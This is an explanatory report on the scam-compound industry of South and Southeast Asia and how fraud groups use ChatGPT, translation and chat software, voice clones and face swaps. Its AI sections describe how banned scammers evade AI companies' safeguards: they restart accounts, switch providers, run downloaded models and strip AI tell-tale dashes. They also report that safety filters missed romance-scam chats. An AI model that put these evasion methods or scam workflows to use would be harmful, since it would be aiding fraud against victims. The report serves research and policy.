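# Generative AI in the scam industry of South and Southeast Asia, and the limits of police response

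## How the scam industry of South and Southeast Asia works

Online fraud in South and Southeast Asia is an organised industry. Criminal companies employ teams of a dozen to several hundred workers, who contact strangers by phone or online and deceive them into sending money. The best-known workplaces are scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers run frauds for one or more of these companies. Most compounds are in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and some of the workers are held there by force. Other teams work from a rented hotel, a flat or what looks like an ordinary call centre.

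The UN human rights office cites estimates that at least 300,000 people work in these operations across Southeast Asia, with 74% of the compounds in the Mekong region (UN Geneva, 2026). *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Geneva-based research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), uses the same figure for the number of people trafficked into compounds, although it also describes many of the workers as willing.

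### From gambling to fraud

*Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) traces the industry to Taiwan in the 1990s, where gangs ran scams by phone. In one early scheme, a scratch-card lottery, the gangs led ticket buyers to believe they had won, then asked them to pay tax on the prize before collecting it, according to The People's Map of Global China, a research website on Chinese activity abroad. In the early 2000s the gangs turned to victims in mainland China. They moved as police caught up with them, and from the early 2010s they settled in Southeast Asia, where borders were porous, premises were cheap and local elites were willing to protect them. Most were small at the time and worked from flats, villas and hotel rooms. By 2017 the Chinese government claimed to know of such operations in at least 40 countries, according to *The Scam Compounds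 Brief Special Issue* (Humanity Research Consultancy, 2026).

The bigger premises came from the gambling industry. GI-TOC reported that most of Cambodia's roughly 150 casinos had Chinese owners and were in the coastal town of Sihanoukville. The town also had a legal online gambling trade until 2019, when China persuaded Cambodia to outlaw it. When the pandemic stopped tourism, many casinos closed, and others looked for new income in illegal online gambling and fake investments. Jeremy Douglas of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said in The Jakarta Post's *Inside the living hell of Cambodia's scam operations* (2022) that gangs moved their casinos online, and some "then did a pivot and added online and phone scams". Loughlin (2025), a political scientist who studies Cambodia, points out that the buildings were easy to convert. *Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) found that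 the networks redeployed workers from online gambling and forcibly recruited tens of thousands more. The pandemic helps explain the size of the fraud, which began some twenty years earlier.

At first the victims were mostly Chinese. In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that fraud run from abroad against residents of China broke Chinese criminal law. The opinion left out victims elsewhere, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), argues that the gangs took this as a signal to target foreigners instead. A second opinion, in 2024, covered foreign victims too, but offenders still rarely face consequences for defrauding them. The commission advises the US Congress on security risks from China, so its account of Beijing's motives calls for some caution. The switch to foreign victims meant that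 companies that had worked in Chinese had to write convincingly to Americans, Japanese and Indians, so they needed staff who knew other languages or software that could translate.

### Who runs, guards and supplies a compound

A large scam compound works like an industrial park, with a landlord and tenants. Most compounds have a Chinese-speaking landlord, according to Mina Chiang, founder of Humanity Research Consultancy, in *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. KK Park, one of the largest, was near the Thai border in the Myanmar town of Myawaddy and held about 30,000 people on 210 hectares in November 2024, Amerhauser and Goodwin report. A separate management company ran each of its six zones, and individual scam syndicates leased or bought space inside them. By January 2026, little of KK Park was still standing.

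Chinese actors often provide the compounds' guards, some through private security companies, and local police or armed groups add their own men. In Myawaddy, the armed group is the Border Guard Force, a semi-autonomous part of Myanmar's military. The EU, Britain and the United States have sanctioned the force's leader, Saw Chit Thu. Politicians and business families matter more than the guards because they decide where a compound may open and can keep the police away. The tycoon Chen Zhi, whom American prosecutors have indicted over scam centres across Cambodia, was an adviser to the country's prime minister, with ministerial rank, before he was arrested and extradited to China in January 2026. Franceschini and colleagues stress that scam operations need stability and protection from powerful people, contrary to the common picture of lawless borderlands.

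Compounds also need ordinary suppliers to provide constant electricity, fast internet, water, food deliveries, refuse collection and transport for workers. Amerhauser and Goodwin think it likely that the industry has become an important employer in many areas, with local shops and restaurants depending on the workers' spending.

The window bars, barbed wire and inward-facing cameras at scam compounds serve mainly to keep workers from leaving. Workers sleep in crowded dormitories and sit at rows of computers for twelve hours a day or more, sometimes at night to match the victims' waking hours. Managers live on the top floors or in nearby luxury flats. Some workers came knowingly for the pay, but traffickers deceived or forced others.

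Most of the Chinese-speaking operations further afield are what Humanity Research Consultancy calls outposts, in which one leadership team runs one business without a landlord. Le (2026), in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, reported a case in Vietnam that fits this description. In October 2026, police in Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over a romance scam run from a rented hotel. The group had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia, and the police put its takings at 50 billion dong, nearly $2 million. To avoid attention, it hired almost no Vietnamese and did not target Vietnamese victims.

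### A romance-baiting case in three stages

The most labour-intensive fraud is romance-baiting, in which weeks of friendly or romantic chat lead the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it pig butchering, but researchers increasingly avoid the term because it demeans the victims. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, divide it into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders: 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in senior or specialist jobs such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. They also spoke to five victims. These accounts show how a typical case passes from one worker to the next.

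The Hook is first contact. A junior worker creates social media profiles with bought identities and sends out large numbers of opening messages, many of which look like texts to a wrong number. One survivor from Myawaddy played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The team chose this industry because most men would not ask much about it, and because a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money. Within a few conversations, the worker learns the job of anyone who answers, where they live, and whether they have family or have ever invested. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep doubting, because the next stage takes weeks of work. It invites the rest to move to an encrypted app, where the social media platform can no longer see the conversation.

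During the Line, the worker builds trust by messaging the victim every day for weeks or months. Several workers may take turns behind the same persona, following detailed playbooks and working to quotas. The woman from the beauty industry remembers details about the victim, shares invented troubles of her own, occasionally mentions that her investments are doing well, and offers to teach the victim how to invest. If the victim insists on seeing her, the company arranges a brief video call, using either a stand-in or software that changes the caller's face.

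Once the victim trusts the persona, the junior worker must hand the case to a senior specialist for the Sinker, the stage where the company takes the money. The specialist guides the victim to a fake cryptocurrency exchange that the company controls, often with customer service and two-factor login like the real ones. The first small investment shows a profit, which the victim can withdraw. The victim then makes larger deposits under growing pressure. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the company demands an invented fee or claims the account is frozen, and this goes on until the victim has nothing left or stops paying. Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

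Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with a staff of about 300, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by the division's personnel officers. About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, worked on the Hook and Line stages, writing messages. The other 13%, about 40 people, were upper management, who handled the Sinker stage, strategy, money laundering and the technical systems.

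That is good evidence about one division, but the researchers generalise beyond it when they write in their abstract that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks. Nobody has made a similar count elsewhere, and a company that specialises in another kind of fraud may divide its staff quite differently. The order of work is better supported, because insiders from across their sample described the same handover to senior staff before the money stage.

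### Quicker frauds, and India's three roles

Other frauds take less time. Fake trading schemes use the same kind of counterfeit platform without the romance. They draw people in through advertisements, some featuring a deepfaked politician or celebrity, or through chat groups full of supposed investors. In a task scam, the victim earns small sums for trivial online jobs such as rating products, then has to deposit money to unlock better-paid tasks or to collect earnings that exist only on the screen.

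In digital arrest, a scam common in India, callers pose as police officers or other officials and frighten victims into paying. They tell the victim that their name has come up in a criminal case, then keep them on a video call, sometimes for days, until they pay to settle it. The case is invented, and Indian law has no arrest by video. This kind of impersonation needs a set that looks official. Amerhauser and Goodwin write that after the Thai military occupied the Cambodian border town of O'Smach in December 2025, it showed foreign attachés and journalists a scam compound with rooms that looked like Singaporean and Australian police offices.

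Scam compounds abroad and fraudsters within India both target people in India. The country also supplies workers to the industry. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, reported in 2025 that the government had brought 2,907 citizens home from scam centres in Southeast Asia. Twenty-eight of the people charged over the hotel in Thanh Hoa were Indian.

The third role is older and has little to do with compounds. Western companies that moved their customer service to India created a large workforce with good English and call-centre training, and fraudsters recruit from it. Some hide behind registered firms. In November 2023 police uncovered a network of companies in India's tech-support trade with affiliates in Britain, the United States and Australia. *New research reveals the motivations and tactics used by call centre fraudsters*, from the University of Portsmouth, describes operations that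 target North America, Europe and Southeast Asia, and reports that some people in the Indian call-centre industry regard the work as a legitimate career. Foreign groups have also taken an interest in India. In March 2025 police in Goa arrested three people, one of them from Kazakhstan, on suspicion of planning scam call centres there.

### Services for hire

A new scam company has to build very little of this itself. Sellers on messaging apps and hidden websites offer scripts, software for tracking victims, copies of trading platforms, SIM cards, stolen personal data and access to bank accounts. Data can be extremely cheap. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite a database of 100,000 German phone numbers on offer for €5. Much of what these sellers offer is local, because a local phone number or a real home address makes a caller believable. Koroleva reports in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected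 Criminal Economy* (2026) that Delphine Schantz, UNODC's representative for the region, compares the result to corporate franchising, with the same networks selling laundering, trafficking and data harvesting to many customers. UNODC puts 2025 losses from scams in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion.

These services let people with fewer skills enter the trade. The founder of a scam operation once had to understand money laundering, know how to break into databases and build a team from scratch. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam now costs less than $4,000 to start, using second-hand phones and computers. His estimate doesn't include running costs, which can be high, especially for a company too big to hide. According to figures Amerhauser and Goodwin collected, scam centres in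 Ukraine reportedly pay $10,000 to $15,000 a month for police protection alone.

Amerhauser and Goodwin found little friction between rival groups, perhaps because supplies are so plentiful. The friction they did find was over payment channels and laundering, which suggests that moving the money is harder than finding victims.

### How the money moves

In most of these frauds, the scammer tricks the victim into making the payment. Banks call this authorised payment fraud, to distinguish it from theft in which the criminal makes the payment without the account holder's consent. The money then changes hands several times before the scam company can spend it.

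A bank transfer usually goes first to a mule account, which launderers have rented, bought or opened under a false name. In Thailand, people sell access to their accounts for 500 to 1,000 baht, roughly $15 to $30. Many mules know or half know what they are doing. Others are victims, including people who have already lost money to a romance scam and let the supposed partner use their account. Traffickers have even taken people from Thailand to Cambodia for their bank accounts. The accounts work because the money leaves them quickly. Amerhauser and Goodwin report that in a network run from Colombian prisons, funds rarely stayed in one account for more than five minutes.

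From the mule accounts, the money often goes into cryptocurrency, digital money whose transactions are recorded on a public ledger called a blockchain. Criminals prefer stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar. Victims of fake trading platforms often bypass the mule accounts and send cryptocurrency straight to the criminals. Launderers then move it through many digital wallets, and sometimes through services that pool many users' funds and pay them out again. This makes the trail hard to follow, even though every transfer remains on record. Each border the money crosses also brings another police force and legal system into the case.

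Scam companies seldom launder money alone. Specialised intermediaries, which Amerhauser and Goodwin call gateway companies, connect them with launderers for a fee and know the banking rules of the victims' countries. Finally, exchange dealers in places such as Thailand and Myanmar turn the tokens back into ordinary money, which the owners spend on property and luxury goods or put into the next operation.

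### Where AI comes in

Three kinds of AI tool come up often in accounts of the industry. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on text and can write, translate and hold conversations. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. A face swap replaces one face with another in a picture or live video.

Generative AI tools help at different stages of a scam. LLMs suit the Hook and the Line, which consist almost entirely of typing, often in a language the worker barely knows. Face swaps help when a suspicious victim asks for a video call, and a cloned voice can imitate a relative in trouble. Plenty of fraud uses none of these tools. The Portsmouth researchers found that most of the fraud they studied in Indian call centres was not particularly high-tech. Amerhauser and Goodwin's informants described a business in Colombian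 prisons that ran on smuggled mobile phones, Facebook profiles and a logbook.

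## Translation and chat software used in scam compounds

Compounds that use AI use it mostly for translation. Stubbs, who works for ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that scammers most often ask the company's models to translate a victim's message, then to help write the answer. Some workers paste messages into an ordinary ChatGPT account. Others use commercial software with built-in language models and may never open ChatGPT. This affects who can stop them, because an AI company whose models run inside such software deals with the vendor, not the worker.

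### A message's path through the software

*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study for the Washington security nonprofit C4ADS, gives the most detailed account of the commercial software. Working with the Associated Press, C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines to learn which programs they used, then examined the programs' websites and code. The programs were KT Smart Translation, from a vendor called KT, and 007TG, a suite of 13 products. Both vendors advertised on the messaging app Telegram and presented their software as help for Chinese businesses selling abroad.

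Scam workers can log into social media accounts through KT, which supports 14 platforms, including Facebook and TikTok. KT sends incoming messages to one of four translation services (Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or South Korea's Papago) and shows the worker the result. Together, the four services cover more than 100 languages. A worker in Myanmar posing as a single woman could, for example, use KT to chat with a pastry chef in Turkey who writes in Turkish.

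The worker then has to reply in character. KT includes a roleplay chatbot that stores facts users enter about a profession and suggests replies based on them, so someone who left school early can pass as an engineer or a financial adviser. A second chatbot in the same window searches the web. The worker edits the suggested reply, and KT translates it into Turkish for sending. KT also records the conversation, and a Chinese-speaking supervisor can have the log translated into Chinese at any time.

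Di Girolamo found that KT's chatbots seemed to answer in Chinese whatever language he used, and concluded that the vendor expected mostly Chinese-speaking customers. But the program's menus come in more than a dozen languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Nepali, Sinhala, Burmese and Mizo, a language of north-east India. KT advertises this as support for employees from many countries. These seem to be the workers' languages, since few people who speak them are rich enough to be attractive targets. A worker who reads only Amharic would have to translate the chatbot's suggestion before using it, so the chatbots may be more useful to team leaders.

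007TG's main chat program, SCRM Champion, puts 15 platforms on one screen and has an AI assistant that writes automatic replies and suggests follow-ups. In 2024, someone who appeared to work for 007TG advertised for a freelance engineer to build the program. The requested features included translation of voice messages and of text inside images, as well as reverse translation, which probably meant translating a message into the target's language and back so that the worker could catch mistakes before sending it. It is unclear whether the engineer delivered all of these features.

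### Tracking targets and watching workers

SCRM Champion lets scammers record whom they have contacted, what the target said and who should call next, much as ordinary sales teams do with customers. The system requested in the 2024 advertisement would log new conversations and friend requests, and note when the target had made the first approach. Users could also check whether a colleague had already spoken to someone, and export the contact for others to review.

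Shared records suit romance-baiting, where workers who take turns playing a persona need to know what the others have already told the victim. They also make it less likely that two workers will approach the same person with different stories.

SCRM Champion's vendor also advertised tools for measuring workers, including performance reports and sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotion in a text. The sentiment analysis tracks changes in targets' replies, so a manager could see which workers' targets were responding more warmly without reading the chats. The summary of *Deceptive by Design* attributes sentiment analysis to another 007TG product, CloudSeven, but the main text and the vendor announcement it cites attribute it to SCRM Champion.

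CloudSeven monitors workers' computers, recording their hours, taking screenshots at random and giving managers AI-written reports on each employee's activity. Many lawful employers buy similar software. But in a scam compound, managers may punish a missed quota with violence, and better records make it harder for a trafficked worker to work slowly on purpose or secretly warn a target.

### Limits of the software analysis

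Di Girolamo could see only part of each program. For KT and CloudSeven, he had the front end, the code that runs on the user's computer. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, but the vendor published a list of the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which the program sent requests to other companies' software.

| Product | AI models found | Basis | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Four translation services; GPT-4 and Gemini for chatbots | Vendor's website and front-end code; for GPT-4, the chatbot's own answer | Who owns the vendor |
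| SCRM Champion | OpenAI models, with others possible through an intermediary called Dify | Vendor's list of APIs | Which particular models it uses |
| CloudSeven | More than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama | Front-end code | Whether the computer-monitoring component uses any of them |

The identification of GPT-4 has the weakest support. C4ADS asked KT's roleplay and web-search chatbots which model they ran on, and both answered GPT-4. Chatbots often misidentify their own model, and a vendor can instruct them to give a particular answer. CloudSeven's long list of models available to customers is little evidence of which ones scammers chose.

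Scammers clearly used these products, but the evidence that the vendors designed them for scammers is circumstantial. KT took payment in cryptocurrency through Tron, a network popular with criminal groups. It named a Singapore company that doesn't appear in the country's register, and its websites carried testimonials under false names with photographs apparently taken from LinkedIn. Several 007TG products helped users run large numbers of accounts without being detected by a platform. But exporters also need to translate chats and manage several accounts, and the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* describes the software as having both legitimate and criminal uses. Alibaba Cloud listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its marketplace.

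007TG, now defunct, announced in December 2025 that hackers had crippled its servers and that it was closing. HiSeven, the Singapore-registered company that Di Girolamo believes ran it, wound down its websites the same month. Trade on Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace with strong ties to the scam industry, stopped at about the same time, although C4ADS could not confirm a link. Web pages that had advertised 007TG then pointed visitors to Haiwang SCRM, a product whose website Chinese authorities had seized as part of a criminal case.

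### What insiders told interviewers

The best source on how workers actually use AI is the interviews by Gressel and colleagues, who added questions about AI to their study during 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Their employers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. If that rule was common, the Chinese models on CloudSeven's list may have had few users in compounds.

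Most of the work was copying and pasting. Workers pasted a rough draft, or the output of a translation program, into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite the text in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They translated messages into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and Portuguese. They also pasted the victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked it to write a reply.

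The researchers called these language tasks routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 insiders (26 or more) reported them. They called three experimental uses emerging, meaning that under 35% (at most 11) reported them. Some teams had a model write many variations of the "wrong number" message so that the openings were not identical. Some managers handed out collections of instructions that had worked well. In a few trials, one worker used a model to answer several victims at the same time. No insider described a chatbot handling the whole trust-building stage alone. The researchers later tested this in a week-long experiment.

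The way the researchers found their interviewees limits what a result of thirty-four out of thirty-four can prove. They recruited through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and for good ethical reasons spoke only to people who were safe and mentally stable enough to take part. The sample therefore leaves out most people still inside the compounds. It may also include several people from the same compound or circle of survivors, who would be describing the same office. For safety, the researchers worked from notes and made no recordings. Two of them coded a shared set of interviews and largely agreed, which makes their reading of the notes more reliable but doesn't make the sample more representative.

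The interviews show that ChatGPT was an everyday tool in the places the interviewees knew, but not what share of all scam workers used it or how much more money it brought in. Other evidence is consistent with this. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who went to Bangkok for a customer service job, instead spent four months in KK Park, where he saw ChatGPT in use. OpenAI's records of banned accounts describe similar tasks.

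### One worker and 50,000 targets

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from Kerala, India, used KT for about a month after traffickers took him to Tai Chang, a compound in Myanmar. He had to pose as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. The Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), part of a joint investigation with the American documentary programme FRONTLINE, reports that his supervisors gave him four days to make each person fall in love. On a typical shift, he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles while supervisors carrying electric batons walked between the desks.

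Koorimannil smuggled out records of his work, which show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, including a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), he said he was beaten for poor results, and he paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release.

The two numbers in his story measure different things, since even 100 new chats a day would have reached only about 3,000 people in a month. Most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message. The records don't show how many of them lost money, so the news agency goes too far in calling them all victims. But the records date from the time, unlike the interviews, and show how many people one unwilling worker reached with this software.

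The reporters asked TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, to follow payments to the software vendors. Blockchain records are public, so an investigator who knows which digital wallets belong to a scam network can see whether those wallets paid for software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), payments between April 2024 and December 2025 connected 007TG to at least four known scam networks that together received at least $75 million.

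That figure is what 007TG's customers took in, and they might have made nearly as much without the software. It is also a minimum, because the tracing covers only networks that investigators had already identified. Even so, it is tiny compared with the at least $88.3 billion that UNODC estimates scams cost the wider region in 2025. The tracing is good evidence that scam networks bought 007TG, but it doesn't show that the industry depends on it.

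### Any worker, any market

Before translation software, a company that wanted to defraud Japanese people had to recruit or traffic someone who knew Japanese. Translation built into the chat window lets managers assign any worker to any market. Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, could target people in Germany and Indonesia in the same shift.

Chatbots also make it worthwhile to target people who speak less common languages. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a task scam, probably run from Cambodia, that sent out job offers in English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. A company would probably not keep staff for each of those languages, but one person with a chatbot can try them all in an afternoon and drop any that bring no replies.

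Di Girolamo argues that translation also lets scam operators now recruit people, including by deception, regardless of the languages they know. Translated logs let a supervisor who reads only Chinese check on a worker writing to someone in Arabic.

Google Translate and Papago both existed before ChatGPT, and scammers could have used them. Language models mainly add control over tone. The workers who pasted translations into ChatGPT for rewriting already had the meaning but wanted the text to sound like a particular kind of person.

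OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Its members commented on posts about golf and mostly approached men who seemed to be over 40, many of them in medical jobs. They gave ChatGPT a biography for each invented woman and sometimes asked for a flirtatious tone. Even fluent messages can fail. Some targets told the group that it was a scam, and some of its public comments got no response, though other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars. Written translation also helps less in frauds that depend on live speech, such as digital arrest, where the caller has to sound like an Indian police officer.

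### What the AI companies have done

OpenAI has published more about scam compounds than the other AI companies whose models are used in these programs. It usually bans the scammers' accounts and shares what it has learned with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concluded that scammers were mainly fitting AI into existing methods. One group, probably in Cambodia, sent Americans text messages inviting them to join WhatsApp groups about investing. The scammers scripted a conversation in which half a dozen members discussed their trades, some confidently and some nervously, and translated all of it from Chinese in one block. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT for office work such as assigning desks and dormitory beds, and some of its staff asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud.

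OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The network combined ordinary use of ChatGPT with a chatbot that answered automatically, which OpenAI called unusual. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) adds that the fake agency pressed men to complete tasks that required large payments. Other accounts that OpenAI banned in the same round posed as law firms and approached people who had already lost money to fraud.

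OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police to demand fines. They created images of forged passports and legal notices. They also kept lists of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and mentioned escape attempts in some conversations. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI estimated that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the losses they mentioned.

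OpenAI's reports draw on scammers' actual requests, which no outside researcher can see. But they cover only the accounts OpenAI caught, and the company has an interest in looking vigilant. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. Even if that is correct, the two uses are hard to compare, because checking a suspicious text protects one potential victim, while a scammer can send a single translated message to thousands.

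Detection often depends on an outside clue. WhatsApp supplied the lead in the Poipet case, and the group behind the fake investment chats happened to text an OpenAI investigator. A request to translate "Did you sleep well?" into Japanese does not by itself reveal a scam. Gressel and colleagues found that popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations they tested.

A ban usually does not stop a scam group. OpenAI says that large centres often try to start again with small changes. After WhatsApp removed the investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor's false reports were to blame. Cambodian groups also told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers now associate with AI. Banned groups can also switch to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the people the company banned, including scammers,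 appeared to be using several companies' models.

After the Associated Press shared its findings on KT and 007TG, OpenAI banned three accounts that had been supporting scams. OpenAI and Google told the news agency that they had robust programmes to stop scammers from using their tools. The reporters found no evidence that the technology companies had broken the law.

### Identity checks and other proposals

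Di Girolamo proposes that AI companies verify their customers' identities before giving them API access, as banks already do when someone opens an account. One software vendor may serve many scam companies, so refusing that vendor access would affect them all at once.

KT and 007TG show how well checks on API customers might work. KT would have trouble with even a basic check, because the company it names isn't in Singapore's register. 007TG would probably have passed, because HiSeven was a real company with offices in several countries and a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud. To catch it, an AI company would have had to look at what the customer was selling and to whom, which takes more work than confirming a name. The checks would also miss workers who copy and paste using ordinary accounts.

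He also proposes that translation companies monitor the volume and origin of requests. This could pick up a pattern that no single message reveals, such as one account translating affectionate chats with hundreds of people. But the company would have to analyse private conversations, and a busy customer service desk might show much the same pattern. VPNs also make the origin of a request less informative.

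Both measures work best if many companies adopt them. CloudSeven was built so that a customer who lost access to one model could switch to another, and several models on its list, including Llama and Gemma, can be downloaded. No provider can ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Identity checks would still hinder small operators, who depend on cheap software that works straight away, but they probably would not stop a large syndicate with its own technical staff.

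AI companies in the United States have little legal reason to spend money on preventing scams. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told the Associated Press that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero." The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that harm people through manipulation, but Di Girolamo points out that it doesn't explicitly ban the kind of software scammers use. American and British prosecutors can charge the person who commits the fraud, but it is unclear whether they can charge the person who sold the software.

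He therefore suggests that the authorities set criteria for when a vendor is knowingly helping scammers. China's Ministry of Public Security has gone further and proposed a law aimed at companies that supply cybercriminals with infrastructure. Action against vendors would avoid some weaknesses of account bans, since a vendor that changes AI providers still has to advertise, take payments and support its customers. But it would require evidence of what the vendor knew, and in the case of KT, C4ADS could not even identify the vendor.

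## Cloned voices and swapped faces

Text chat hides a scam worker's voice and face, but a phone call reveals the voice and a video call reveals both. Software can now change either. This helps more when the caller pretends to be a relative, whose voice is hard to imitate without software. It helps less when the caller pretends to be a police officer, because few people know what a particular officer sounds like.

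### How the software works

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the person. A model trained on many speakers turns the recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, including its pitch, tone and accent. A text-to-speech system then uses those numbers to read any text aloud in that voice. Cloning needs very little recorded speech. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people from each person's recorded answers to just two prompts. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

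A scammer who uses a text-to-speech clone on a call has to type each reply, play sentences prepared in advance or let a chatbot generate the replies. Typing leaves awkward pauses. Live voice conversion avoids them because the scammer speaks and the software changes the sound of the voice while keeping the words and timing. But it doesn't translate, and some of the scammer's own accent and phrasing may come through.

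A live face swap works on one video frame at a time. The software finds the scammer's face, tracks its position and expression, generates the other face in the same pose and blends it into the picture. It then passes the result to the calling app as if it came from the webcam. The hair, hands, body and room usually remain the scammer's own. The swap can visibly fail when a hand crosses the face or the head turns far to one side, so short calls are safer for the scammer than long ones.

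### Relatives, colleagues and public figures

Callers pretended to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning. They relied on a bad line, on crying, and on the victim guessing a name. A clone imitates the real grandchild's voice, and other software can make the grandchild's number appear on the victim's phone.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a test of this combination on 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. Participants found calls in a familiar cloned voice from a trusted number highly persuasive, above all when the story was a family emergency. Seven pairs are too few to give a success rate. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 American adults, who heard recordings of scam calls or read transcripts. Up to 36% said they would or might comply when the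 caller posed as a relative in distress, against 16.5% across all five kinds of scam. The calls were to an imaginary victim, though. A real call would put people under more pressure, but they could also hang up.

It is harder to say how often gangs in the region do this. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*, Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, listed voice cloning among scam centres' uses of AI. Julia Dickson of CSIS described callers posing as someone's child or grandchild. Both are well placed to know, but neither gave a verifiable case.

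A victim may remember the caller well and still be unable to tell whether software produced the voice. Gil's *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* describes an Australian couple who lost more than $2.5 million after clicking on an investment advertisement. The scammer knew the right financial terms and had a British accent, which could have come from software or from a British employee. To find out which, investigators would need a recording of the call, the software on a seized computer or a confession, but victims seldom record their calls.

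Fake videos of public figures leave better evidence, because investigators can compare the file with genuine footage. CaraComp's *Deepfake Video Scam* (2026) describes a businessman in Kozhikode, Kerala, who trusted a video of India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and sent about 14.5 million rupees (roughly $150,000) in 30 payments. CaraComp has an interest in such stories because it sells face-recognition software, so its account is weaker evidence than a police or court record. Here the AI-generated video replaces the forged newspaper endorsement. Scammers don't have to run software live, and they can reach any number of people with one file.

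### Officials on a video call

Recent Indian police cases show that "digital arrest" scammers can obtain large sums through impersonation and threats. In November 2026 police in Latur, Maharashtra, arrested six people over a scam in which a 66-year-old retired telecoms employee lost 2.85 million rupees (about $30,000). The callers allegedly posed as officers from the police, an anti-terrorism squad and the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering. They threatened the victim with false charges and public humiliation, according to Rediff's *How Cyber Crooks Used 'Digital Arrest' To Swindle Rs 28.51 Lakh* (2026). Mishra (2026) reports in *IIT grad, bank manager among 6 held for 'digital arrest' scam* that impersonators in a Mumbai case threatened to arrest an older person's family and obtained 11.2 million rupees. The six people arrested included a bank manager.

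In *Digital arrest*, Ashish (2026), a serving Indian police officer, describes the scam as theatre, with uniforms, forged identity cards, simulated offices and extra callers playing senior officers. In his view, the criminal's greatest weapon is fear, not technology. The victim has usually never met the supposed officer, so an actor in uniform does not need a face swap.

AI could still make digital arrest scams cheaper to stage. One worker with face-swap software could play several officers, or look like a real judge whose photograph the victim can find online. Image generators also make it faster to forge documents, as in the Poipet network that used ChatGPT to create fake legal notices. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court urged the government to make digital arrest a separate offence and stressed the need for a law on deepfakes, according to Webindia123's *Supreme Court urges Centre to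 criminalise digital arrest* (2026).

### Faces for invented people

When a persona is invented, the victim has no real voice or face to compare it with, but the person on the video call still has to match the photographs the victim has seen. Before face swaps, a company needed a model who resembled the photographs, or had to build the persona around a model it already employed. Face swaps let almost any worker appear as the woman in the stolen photographs.

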